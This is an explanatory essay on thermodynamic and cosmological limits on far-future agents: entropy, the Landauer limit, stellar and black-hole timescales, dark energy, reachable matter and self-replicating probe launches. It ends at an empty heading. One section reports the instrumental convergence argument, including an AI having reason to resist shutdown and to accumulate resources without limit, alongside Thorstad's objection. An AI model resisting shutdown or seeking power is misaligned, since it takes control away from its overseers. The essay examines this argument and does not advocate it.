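# What goal-directed agents would do given thermodynamic limits on the far future

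## Entropy, erasing a bit, and agents that want more resources

Thermodynamics, the branch of physics that deals with heat and work, limits what anyone can ever accomplish. Every activity uses up some usable energy, no process increases the total, and so far as physicists can tell, the universe as a whole is running down. This hardly matters over a human lifetime, but over trillions of years it becomes the main constraint on what a civilization, or a machine with a fixed goal, could achieve. People often use this limit to argue about why the night sky shows no trace of other civilizations, or how far a very capable AI system would go in gathering matter and energy. Their arguments combine physics, most of it from the nineteenth century, with a little decision theory, the study of how an agent with given goals would choose.

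### Entropy, free energy and heat death

A heat engine between a kilogram of water at 90 °C and a kilogram at 10 °C can draw heat from the hot water, turn some of it into work and pass the rest to the cold water. A perfect engine would stop when both reached about 47.5 °C, after delivering about 21 kilojoules of work, enough to lift a one-tonne car about two metres. If the two kilograms are mixed instead, the water settles at 50 °C and holds exactly as much energy as before, but no engine working with that water alone can get any work from it.

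Physicists track what the mixing destroyed with entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a body's particles fit its outward description. If the number of arrangements is W, the entropy is k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Hot water beside cold water has far fewer possible arrangements than the same water when it is lukewarm throughout. Random motion takes the particles from the rarer kind of arrangement to the more common kind, and practically never back. This is why the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, which is the second law of thermodynamics.

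The same law explains why the engine works and why it stops. A body at temperature T that takes in heat Q gains entropy Q/T, with T in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. Heat leaving the hot water therefore removes less entropy than the same heat would add to the cold water. The engine only has to pass enough heat to the cold water to make up for the entropy the hot water lost, and it can turn the rest into work. As the two temperatures approach each other, the share of heat it can turn into work shrinks, reaching zero when they are equal. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work in this way. Total energy is conserved, but agents use up free energy when they act.

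Heat death is a state in which no usable energy differences remain, so no more work can be done. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2003), in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1854. In the classical version, everything reaches one temperature and no heat engine can run. The astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin (1997), in *A Dying Universe*, explain that an expanding universe never reaches that state, because its temperature keeps changing. But its expansion can become so smooth that entropy stops rising inside any region that grows with it, and then no work can be done either. Adams and Laughlin call this cosmological heat death, and for several kinds of universe they left open whether it ever happens.

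### What it costs to erase a bit

The useful measure for an agent planning to use up a supply of order is negentropy, or how far the supply is from its own heat death. A system's negentropy is the highest entropy it could have, given its energy, minus the entropy it has now. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this to bits. For instance, the two kilograms of water would gain about 65 joules per kelvin of entropy on mixing, so before mixing they hold roughly 7 × 10^24 bits of negentropy.

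It also matters whether an agent can control the system. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) use "reservoir" only for a finite body that an agent can manipulate, such as a battery or the two buckets. A "bath" is an effectively endless body whose temperature the agent cannot influence, such as the cosmic microwave background. This faint radiation left over from the early universe fills all of space and is now at about 3 kelvin.

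We can use these terms to derive the minimum energy needed to erase information. Suppose a memory holds N bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an agent wants to set them all to 0 to reuse the memory.

1. Before the reset the memory could be in any of 2^N arrangements, so its entropy is k ln(2^N), which equals Nk ln 2.
2. After the reset only one arrangement is possible, so the entropy is zero.
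3. By the second law, the entropy of something else must rise by at least Nk ln 2.
4. If that something is a bath at temperature T, the agent can raise its entropy only by heating it, since a bath is already as disordered as its energy allows. The heat required is T times the entropy, or NkT ln 2.
5. Energy is conserved, so the agent must supply that heat as work.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, kT ln 2, is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. It is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and about a hundredth of that at the present temperature of the microwave background. The argument assumes that the agent does not know the values of the bits. If it had a record of them, it could flip only the 1s, which has no minimum energy requirement, but the record also takes up memory. A computer whose steps are all reversible need not erase anything as it runs,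 but random errors occur in any physical machine, and removing them requires erasure.

The T in the formula applies only when the entropy goes into a bath, as in step 4. An agent with a reservoir that is still out of balance can put the entropy there instead, and Bennett and colleagues show that erasing each bit then uses up one bit of negentropy, at any temperature. An ideal engine running between the two buckets can drive an ideal eraser that empties into the cooler one, and the water will absorb about 7 × 10^24 random bits before it is lukewarm, whatever the temperature of the sky. This bears directly on the proposal by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, that advanced civilizations may be lying dormant until the sky is colder.

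All of this applies to more than computers. Bennett and colleagues note that a civilization bent on moving matter into some pattern, such as galaxy-sized works of art, would lose negentropy to friction just as a computer loses it to errors. Sandberg and colleagues argue more generally that any action with a discernible effect must leave the world in a distinguishable state, and so can count as information processing. This may not capture everything worth doing, but it seems right as an account of what actions use up.

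### Agents, maximizers and convergent goals

A goal-directed agent has goals concerning the world and beliefs about it, and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, characterizes artificial agents in roughly this way, and the description also fits a person, a company or a well-coordinated civilization. Saying that such an agent wants something means that its choices serve that end, whether or not it feels anything.

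A maximizer is a stricter kind of agent. It assigns every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability given that action. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines machines whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker's goal is also close to resource-linear, meaning that its fulfilment grows in proportion to the resources spent on it. Twice the metal and free energy would make about twice as many paperclips. A gardener who wants a single garden in good order does not have a resource-linear goal, because past some point more land and water do nothing for the garden.

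*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives a short version of the standard argument that a capable agent would be a maximizer. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro claims that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove flaws of this sort and end up maximizing expected utility. The inference is weaker than it looks. Bostrom points out that an agent with somewhat incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone in a position to exploit them, and Tarsney, who assumes maximization in his own model, doubts that optimization must produce it. The maximizer is best treated as an idealization, useful because one can work out what it would do.

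A goal-directed agent would, for a very wide range of goals, gather resources and try to stay in existence. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes this argument about advanced AI systems, and Omohundro's talk illustrates it with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since having more of them helps with almost any goal. Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a very modest goal may keep gathering resources. In Bostrom's example, a maximizer that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on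 gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, provided it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing it cared about by checking.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the resource half of the argument. Its model universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. The agent can use resources taken from one region to act in another. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens to some region and can exploit it for at least as many resources as the exploitation uses. Adding that exploitation to a plan that would have left the region alone never makes the plan worse, provided the plan has the start-up resources to spare. It makes the plan better whenever the extra resources allow an action elsewhere that the agent values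 and could not otherwise take. The proof is short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that it will look trivial to anyone already persuaded by the informal argument, but it makes the conditions explicit. An agent leaves a region alone if its own utility function gives it a reason to, or if exploiting the region would use more resources than it yields.

So the claim concerns tendencies. Omohundro describes his "drives" as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom lists circumstances that weaken them, including technology too poor to make expansion worthwhile and rivals who already hold everything within reach. Tarsney interprets "most goals" by imagining a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. An aim is convergent if the resulting agent is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. Power meets this definition, but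 many choices cannot be ranked by how much power they give an agent until we know its goals. The prediction is firmer when the agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a sharper objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Even if resources would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue them, still less that it will do so on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

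The objection is strong against using "resources are useful" to forecast how the AI systems people build will behave. It is much weaker against claims about a maximizer whose only goal is linear in resources, because such an agent by definition has no other goal to weigh against gaining more. The thermodynamic argument relies only on the weakest of Thorstad's three propositions, since more negentropy expands what an agent could do, whatever its goal.

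### Physical eschatology

Until the late 1970s hardly anyone had tried to calculate how much could be done in the far future. The astronomer Martin Rees brought the theological term eschatology, the doctrine of last things, into astrophysics with the title of a 1969 article. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) reported finding very few papers on the end of the universe and complained of their "apologetic or jocular style". His lectures took the laws of physics as known and unchanging. He tentatively concluded that an ever-expanding universe does not freeze into permanent stillness, that life can survive in it indefinitely, and that distant galaxies may be able to stay in communication. His argument for survival relied on life slowing down and hibernating, in a universe without the dark energy now known to be speeding up the expansion. Dyson insisted that nobody could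 calculate the long-range future in detail without including what intelligent beings might do to it. Adams and Laughlin set life aside and followed stars, galaxies and black holes out to about 10^100 years, counting in "cosmological decades", each ten times as long as the one before. Ćirković, who published an annotated bibliography of the literature in 2003, credits them with naming the field physical eschatology.

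A goal-directed agent's calculations come down to three quantities: how much negentropy it can collect before the expansion of space carries the rest out of reach, how much computing or other work each unit allows, and how long the agent can keep going. The first two limit how many bits it can erase. An agent that has gathered free energy E, and can dispose of entropy only into a bath at temperature T, can erase at most E/(kT ln 2) bits. The available free energy and the bath temperature both change over time, because stars burn through their fuel whether or not anyone uses it and the bath cools as the universe expands.

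## How the universe runs down, and how sure the timetable is

Astronomers can estimate when the stars will run out of fuel and how fast the sky will cool if no agent interferes. Adams and Laughlin worked out most of the dates, and though later work has changed some of them, their 1997 paper is still the natural base for a timetable. Astronomers discovered dark energy a year after the paper appeared. Its nature is still unknown, and the table assumes that it never changes.

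| Years from now | Event | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| about 10^12 | The microwave background cools to its floor | Whether dark energy is constant |
| 10^12 to 10^14 | Galaxies run out of gas for new stars | How quickly they use it |
| 10^13 to 10^14 | The smallest stars go out | Little |
| 10^19 to 10^20 | Galaxies lose most of their dead stars | Effects of dark matter and double stars |
| over 10^34, if ever | Protons decay, and dead stars with them | Whether protons decay at all |
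| 10^67 to 10^99 | Black holes evaporate | Nobody has observed the process |

### The last stars

Heavy stars die before light ones because they burn their larger supply of fuel much faster. Adams and Laughlin estimate a star's lifetime as roughly 10^10 years times its mass in Suns raised to the power −3 or −4, so a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about 10^13 years. Stars below about a quarter of the Sun's mass also use a larger share of their hydrogen, because their gas churns from centre to surface and eventually carries nearly all the hydrogen through the hot core. The smallest star that can burn hydrogen has 8 per cent of the Sun's mass and starts out about a ten-thousandth as bright as the Sun. It takes some 11 trillion years to become 90 per cent helium, then fades into a white dwarf, a dense remnant that no longer burns anything. About 80 per cent of the stars ever formed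 have hardly begun to age.

At its present rate of star formation, a typical spiral galaxy would use up its gas in 5 to 15 billion years, but the rate drops as the gas thins. If the rate drops in proportion to the remaining gas, the galaxy takes 120 to 350 billion years to get down to its last solar mass of gas. Dying stars return some of their gas, which lengthens this time by a factor of three or four, and gas falling in from outside might at most double it. Allowing for a rate that drops faster still, Adams and Laughlin estimate that star formation lasts 10^12 to 10^14 years. They add that it might stop abruptly, and so sooner, once the gas falls below a critical density.

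By number, about 55 per cent of what remains will be white dwarfs and 45 per cent brown dwarfs, objects too light to burn hydrogen. Neutron stars, the collapsed cores of heavy stars, will make up about a quarter of one per cent, and there will be some black holes. The brown dwarfs will still contain unburned fuel, and when two of them collide they can form a new small star. Adams and Laughlin's figures imply about one such collision in our galaxy every 10^11 years. Since such a star burns for about 10^13 years, perhaps a hundred faint stars would be shining at any one time.

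### How galaxies come apart

Stars almost never collide, but they pull on each other as they pass, and each encounter shifts a little energy from one to the other. After enough encounters, some stars move fast enough to leave the galaxy for good. They carry energy away, so the remaining stars sink closer to the centre.

How long this takes depends on the number of stars N, the galaxy's size R and the stars' typical random speed v. No trace of the stars' original orbits remains after about (R/v) × N/(12 ln(N/2)) years. With 10^11 stars, a size of 33,000 light years and a speed of 40 kilometres per second, this is nearly 10^17 years. Escape takes about a hundred times longer, which gives the 10^19 years in the table.

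Orbiting stars also lose energy by giving off gravitational waves, which would eventually bring them all to the galaxy's centre. But this would take about 10^24 years, and most stars will have escaped long before then. The estimate of 10^19 years is probably low, because Adams and Laughlin expect the halo of dark matter around a galaxy to slow the escape. Pairs of stars that orbit each other also complicate the estimate, since they can throw out a passing star or be split up by one.

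### Whether matter itself decays

The dead stars now drift through space, and how long they last depends on whether protons decay and how fast. No experiment has detected a proton decaying, but many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons decay very slowly. Adams and Laughlin assumed a proton lifetime between 10^30 and 10^40 years.

The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan tests this by watching 50,000 tonnes of water for flashes of light. The water contains about 1.7 × 10^34 protons, so if the average lifetime were 10^34 years, more than one proton would decay in the tank each year. In 2020 the experiment's physicists reported a lower limit of 2.4 × 10^34 years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion, the route that the simplest theories favour. At least for that route, this rules out roughly the lowest four of the ten orders of magnitude that Adams and Laughlin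 allowed.

If protons do decay, their decay would also supply a little power. With a proton lifetime of 10^37 years, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would release somewhat under 600 watts until it had decayed away.

If protons do not decay, white dwarfs last far longer. The physicist M. E. Caplan calculated in 2020 that nuclei in a cold white dwarf would still fuse very occasionally, by quantum tunnelling, and that some white dwarfs would survive for up to 10^1100 years before the fusion destroyed them.

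### Black holes, and perhaps everything else

Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that black holes should give off radiation. In the usual picture, pairs of particles appear and vanish in empty space. Near the edge of a black hole, one partner can fall in while the other escapes, and the escaping energy comes from the hole's mass. The radiation's temperature is inversely proportional to that mass, and is about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin for a hole as heavy as the Sun. A hole this cold absorbs far more energy from today's 3-kelvin sky than it emits, so every known black hole is growing. A hole will start to shrink only once the sky is colder than it is.

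A black hole heats up and radiates faster as it shrinks, so its lifetime is proportional to the cube of its mass. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) gives lifetimes of 3 × 10^67 years for a black hole of 1.44 solar masses and 2 × 10^96 years for the giant one in the galaxy M87. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, 2026) puts the heaviest confirmed black hole at about 41 billion solar masses. By the same cube law, it would last nearly 10^99 years, close to the upper end of Adams and Laughlin's range.

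Falcke and colleagues mainly argue that strongly curved space can pull a pair of particles apart anywhere, not only at the edge of a black hole, much as a strong electric field can. Any massive body would then evaporate, with a lifetime that depends mainly on its density and is proportional to the density raised to the power −3/2. Neutron stars would last about 10^68 years, white dwarfs about 10^78, and the Moon about 10^89. The team presents these figures as upper limits, since other processes may destroy the bodies sooner.

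The claim is contested. The physicists Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla published a formal comment on the 2023 paper in which Falcke and colleagues introduced the method. Citing that exchange, Falcke's team grants that its approximation handles electric fields properly but leaves out terms it would need when magnetic fields are present. This is a reason to be wary of applying it to stars. The claim also conflicts with a textbook argument that in space that has no horizon and does not change with time, quantum fields have a stable state of lowest energy, and nothing keeps producing particles. Falcke and colleagues add that they treat a star as a uniform, opaque ball, and that they cannot say whether a single proton could decay like this. A white dwarf consists largely of protons and neutrons, so it cannot vanish unless those particles can.

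The dispute affects the timetable only if protons outlast 10^78 years, because otherwise ordinary proton decay will already have destroyed the white dwarfs. If protons are stable apart from this effect, it would shorten Caplan's 10^1100 years to 10^78. It seems best to treat the lower figure as a conjecture.

### How cold the sky gets

The microwave background cools because the expansion stretches its waves, so its temperature halves when distances double. If dark energy is constant, distances will eventually grow exponentially, by a factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years according to Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*.

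The cooling has a floor, however. In such a universe every observer has a horizon, a distance beyond which no new signal can ever arrive, and quantum theory gives this horizon a temperature just as it does the edge of a black hole. This de Sitter temperature, named after the astronomer Willem de Sitter, is

T = ħH/2πk,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, H the rate at which space expands and k Boltzmann's constant. With today's rate of 2.2 × 10^-18 per second, the top line is 2.3 × 10^-52 joules and the bottom line 8.7 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so T is about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Strictly, H should be the slightly lower rate at which the expansion will settle, which gives 2.2 × 10^-30, but the higher figure is the customary one.

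The background has to cool by a factor of 10^30 to get there, which takes about 1.2 × 10^12 years at Krauss and Starkman's cooling rate. The often-quoted figure is 1.4 × 10^12 years, but the difference is trivial compared with the other entries in the timetable. By then the background's wavelengths will be longer than the distance to the horizon.

An agent cannot use the horizon's warmth as an energy source. Krauss and Starkman point out that a cold body would warm up in the horizon's radiation, but cooling it first takes more free energy than the warming gives back. The agent also cannot release heat into anything colder than the horizon without running a refrigerator. All known black holes are much hotter than the horizon, the heaviest by a factor of more than 10^11, so they will all evaporate eventually.

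The date refers only to the microwave background. The smallest stars will still be shining 1.4 trillion years from now, and Adams and Laughlin expect starlight and other later sources to outshine that background after several trillion years. A machine inside a galaxy would therefore have to wait longer for very cold surroundings, or move away from the stars.

### Whether dark energy is constant

Whatever dark energy did, stars would burn out and protons would decay, if they do decay, much as described, as long as the universe lasted. But the temperature floor depends directly on dark energy. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. If w is constant, the density changes by a factor a^(−3(1+w)) when distances grow by a factor a. At w = −1 the density never changes, and dark energy is a cosmological constant. Above −1 the density falls as space expands,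 and below −1 it rises. The expansion can speed up only if w is below −1/3.

To test whether w changes, cosmologists usually fit the formula w = w0 + wa(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w0 is today's value of w, and wa measures how much w has changed. A cosmological constant has w0 = −1 and wa = 0.

Three kinds of evidence together show how the universe has expanded. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, and its apparent size at different distances reveals how space has expanded. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background give the spacing's actual length. Type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarfs of a standard type, show relative distances by how bright they look.

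The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures galaxy positions from a telescope in Arizona, released the results of its first three years in 2025, based on more than 30 million galaxies and quasars. According to the review *Dark Energy* (Weinberg and White, 2025), DESI, the microwave background and supernovae each fit a cosmological constant on their own, but they disagree about how much matter there is. Letting w change removes much of the disagreement. DESI and the microwave background together depart from a constant by 3.1σ, a gap that chance would produce about once in 500 trials if the error estimates are right. Adding supernovae gives 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue.

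Weinberg and White give several reasons for caution. In the best fit, w changes very fast, and it rises from below −1 to above it, which dark energy made of a single simple field cannot do. The 4.2σ significance also depends on a 2 per cent difference between the distances of nearby and remote supernovae. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO, CMB* that the significance fell to 3.2σ when the Dark Energy Survey, whose catalogue produced the 4.2σ figure, recalibrated its supernovae. They tried five formulas for w with the corrected data and found about 3σ.

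*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) is the survey's final analysis. It adds the clustering of galaxies and the slight distortion of their images by the gravity of matter along the way. Combined with DESI and the microwave background, the survey's data give w0 = −0.82 and wa = −0.63, which is 3.0σ from a cosmological constant. Leaving out one kind of evidence at a time gave significances from 2.3σ to 3.2σ. Without supernovae it was 2.6σ, so the result does not depend entirely on supernova calibration. The survey's data alone reach only 2.2σ. The stronger figures reuse the measurements that produced the original hint, so they are not independent confirmation of it.

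A companion paper from the same survey, *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026), holds w constant over time and finds w = −0.981, with no significant preference for this model over a cosmological constant. This is compatible with a changing w, because a w that starts below −1 and ends above it can average out close to −1.

Newer work has not settled the matter. *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy (or both)?* (November 2026) tests whether the signal could come from a mistake about when the early universe became transparent, and finds that it survives when that history is free to vary. A new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also points to changing dark energy, according to Lea (2026), *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy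 could be fading*, that she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Weinberg and White predicted that the evidence should grow noticeably over several years if the effect is real. At the end of 2026 it is still near 3σ, well short of the 5σ that physicists usually ask for.

### Collapse, slow fading or a rip

If dark energy does change, the universe could end in several ways. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, work out one in which it collapses. In their model, dark energy combines a cosmological constant, which may be negative, with the field of a hypothetical, extremely light particle called an axion. The field behaves like a ball high on the side of a bowl. The expansion of space acts as friction, which used to hold the ball still, so its energy looked constant. The ball has now started to roll, and its energy will thin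 out as space expands.

Their best fit puts matter at 0.28 times today's total density, the axion field at 2.33 times and the constant at −1.61 times. The positive densities fall as space expands, but the negative one does not. Expansion stops when they cancel, about 11 billion years from now, when distances are 1.69 times what they are today. Space then contracts, and everything is crushed together when the universe is 33.3 billion years old, about 20 billion years from now. Using the fit's average values instead, the end comes at 40.3 billion years. Ngo finds about 35 billion in a different model.

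In such a universe, almost nothing in the timetable would happen. A star of a tenth of a solar mass would have used a fraction of one per cent of its fuel, and no known black hole would have evaporated. The sky would cool to no less than about 1.6 kelvin, then warm again.

The evidence for a collapse is thin. Luu and colleagues report that a negative cosmological constant fits the survey's data noticeably better than a positive one, but they used data from before the supernova recalibration. Their fit also allows a constant that is zero or positive. Schilling calls a collapse a "remote possibility", which seems fair.

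Dark energy could also fade towards zero without ever turning negative. Ngo describes how matter would then dominate again and the expansion would slow down forever without stopping. The horizon temperature would fall with the expansion rate and have no minimum above zero, which reopens the question of whether computing could continue forever. The cooling would be slow because distances would grow only as time to the power 2/3. The cosmic microwave background would need around 10^55 years to reach 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin.

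In a rip, w stays below −1, so dark energy gets denser as space expands, and the expansion speeds up until it tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. (Ngo uses "Big Rip" more loosely, for ordinary endless expansion.) The density formula implies that, if w is constant and matter is negligible, distances become infinite after 2/(3|1+w|) times 17.5 billion years, the time scale of expansion under dark energy alone. This is about 120 billion years for w = −1.1 and about 580 billion for w = −1.02. The current hints point away from this ending, since they suggest that w is above −1 today.

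### Why measuring w today does not settle the future

The formula w = w0 + wa(1 − a) describes the past, but it breaks down quickly when extended into the future. With the 2026 values, w reaches −1/3 when distances are about 1.8 times today's, and dark energy stops accelerating the expansion. By the time distances are four times today's, w has passed +1, which in simple models would let pressure waves travel faster than light. Cosmologists don't trust the formula that far ahead, but there is no better one based on current data.

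The past behavior of dark energy is also hard to measure. Its density depends on the sum of all earlier values of w, and distances depend on a further sum over the expansion rate. Weinberg and White conclude that measuring a general history of w is nearly impossible, because quick changes have almost no measurable effect. The past also does little to determine the future in the axion model. Versions with a negative, zero or positive constant can all match today's universe, but they end in collapse, in expansion that slows forever, or in exponential expansion, respectively.

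Even a measurement of w that came out at exactly −1 would have an error bar, so it could not exclude a value very close to −1. Nor could it exclude a field that friction holds in place today but that starts to roll a trillion years from now. If w is really −0.98 and stays there, distances grow as a power of time, roughly t^33, and the expansion rate falls as 33/t. When the last ordinary stars go out, after 10^14 years, the horizon would be about 170 times colder than the minimum temperature implied by w = −1, and it would go on cooling without limit.

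## How much matter and energy an agent could reach

If dark energy stays constant, it limits how far an agent can reach as well as how cold the universe can get. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, and more galaxies pass beyond it every year. Nothing travels faster than light, so this distance limits how much matter an agent starting from Earth could ever collect.

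### Why the reachable universe is finite

Imagine a map that shows every galaxy where it is today and does not stretch as space expands. A ray of light leaving now covers one light year of the map in its first year. Once distances have doubled, a year's travel takes it only half a light year across the map, and once they have doubled again, a quarter. In the long run distances will double about every 12 billion years. If they did so from today, a ray that travelled forever would cover

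∫ c e^(−Ht) dt = c/H ≈ 17.3 billion light years

of the map, where c is the speed of light, H is the expansion rate and the integral runs from now to the endless future. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates the true figure as 16.5 billion. It is slightly smaller because space is still expanding at a higher rate than the one it will settle to. Everything inside that radius is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the "affectable universe".

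The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years on the same map. It contains everything whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. Much of that light travelled when space was smaller, so it crossed more of the map each year. Less than 5 per cent of the observable universe by volume is still reachable. Galaxies at the edge of the reachable region have a redshift of about 1.8, which means expansion has stretched their light to 2.8 times its original wavelength. According to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond that edge. About 25 galaxies enter the observable region each year, while about three leave the reachable region.

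Light sent now can reach galaxies somewhat more than 14.4 billion light years away, the distance at which galaxies now recede at the speed of light, because the expansion carries the light along too. People often put the boundary at that distance, but it lies somewhat farther out.

A ship that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light can, so at 10 per cent of light speed it can reach a thousandth of the volume. It needs energy to maintain that speed, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe launched at half the speed of light would coast to about 4 billion light years. With stops to accelerate again, it could reach 8 billion light years and about eight times as much matter.

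### What the reachable matter consists of

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the mass within range of coasting probes, and within a single supercluster for comparison.

| Region | Radius (billion light years) | All matter (kg) | Stars and their remnants, without black holes (kg) | Planets and other solid bodies (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supercluster | 0.33 | 3.3 × 10^47 | 2.7 × 10^45 | 3.9 × 10^42 |
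| Launch at 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 6.3 × 10^50 | 5.2 × 10^48 | 7.5 × 10^45 |
| Launch at 80% | 7.6 | 4.2 × 10^51 | 3.5 × 10^49 | 5.0 × 10^46 |
| Launch at 99% | 13.3 | 2.3 × 10^52 | 1.9 × 10^50 | 2.7 × 10^47 |

About 85 per cent of this matter is dark matter, which astronomers know only through its gravity. Another 14 per cent is gas spread thinly between the galaxies. Stars and their remnants make up 0.8 per cent, and planets, asteroids and other solid bodies make up about one part in 85,000.

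Nobody knows how to build anything with dark matter, although Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it might supply energy if its particles can annihilate one another. The gas between galaxies may be too thin to be worth gathering. Excluding dark matter and this gas, an agent launching at 99 per cent of light speed can reach about 2.5 × 10^50 kilograms, roughly a ninetieth of the total. There is more dark energy than all matter combined, but it appears unusable in principle.

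The yield also depends on how the agent extracts energy from matter. A typical star radiates about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its whole life. According to Ord, matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, about 80 times the star's fraction. Going from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the reachable mass by only 36, so extracting energy efficiently could add more to the yield than travelling very fast. With efficient extraction, the starlight lost before the agent arrives would also hardly matter.

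### How an agent could launch the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilization with one star could send a machine to every galaxy in range. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can perform. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. By analogy, they chose 30 grams as the mass of a machine that could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself from the rock.

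The power would come from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury would run the first mines. The mined metal would be made into mirrors, which would power more mining. If it takes five years to turn rock into a working mirror, the whole planet would be used up in 31 years. Electromagnetic guns would then fire probes at each galaxy, with no stops on the way. On arrival, each probe would brake with a rocket, build its own swarm and send copies of itself to the surrounding stars.

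| Braking fuel | Launch speed | Mass of a probe | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion case. Each probe carries 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, so 1.5 billion probes carry 1.4 × 10^30 joules. The guns waste half of the energy they receive, and the mirrors deliver a third of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so supplying the launch energy takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

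The mass of the copying machine matters little. With a 500-tonne machine, the mass of a detailed design from 1980, the launches would take about 900 to 11,000 years, depending on the fuel, but that is still very short compared with the flights.

The plan is much more sensitive to the speed of the rockets' exhaust. The ratio of a probe's starting mass to its final mass grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. A fission rocket's exhaust moves at about 4 per cent of light speed, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light needs a starting mass of 31 tonnes to stop with 30 grams left. If the exhaust were a fifth slower, the starting mass would be nearly 1,000 tonnes.

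At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through also grows exponentially with the amount of dust. It is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 are needed and allow for 40. With ten times as much dust, the formula gives 31^10, or several hundred trillion probes for each galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

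The paper does not address a problem with the slower probes. Its dust calculation assumes a cross-section of one square centimetre, but at that width 35 tonnes of uranium would form a rod about 18 kilometres long. A compact ball would expose about 18,000 times the area, and by the same formula practically no unshielded probe would arrive. The fission plan therefore seems to need either a very long, thin probe or a working shield, such as a light screen flying ahead to break up the grains. There is energy to spare for the extra mass, and aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

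The machines must also still work when they arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a cargo able to lie inert between stars could probably lie inert between galaxies. This is a weak inference, since the longest flights would take billions of years. In Ord's version, ships make shorter hops of millions of years and stop to repair, copy and accelerate. Ships travelling at a constant speed would reach half of the galaxies within range in 30 billion years and 99 per cent in 100 billion, when many small stars will still be shining.

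The energy budget looks sound because the agent would have enough energy even if the estimates were far off. The speeds are much less certain, and the bottom row of the mass table is best read as an upper bound.

### When clusters lose touch

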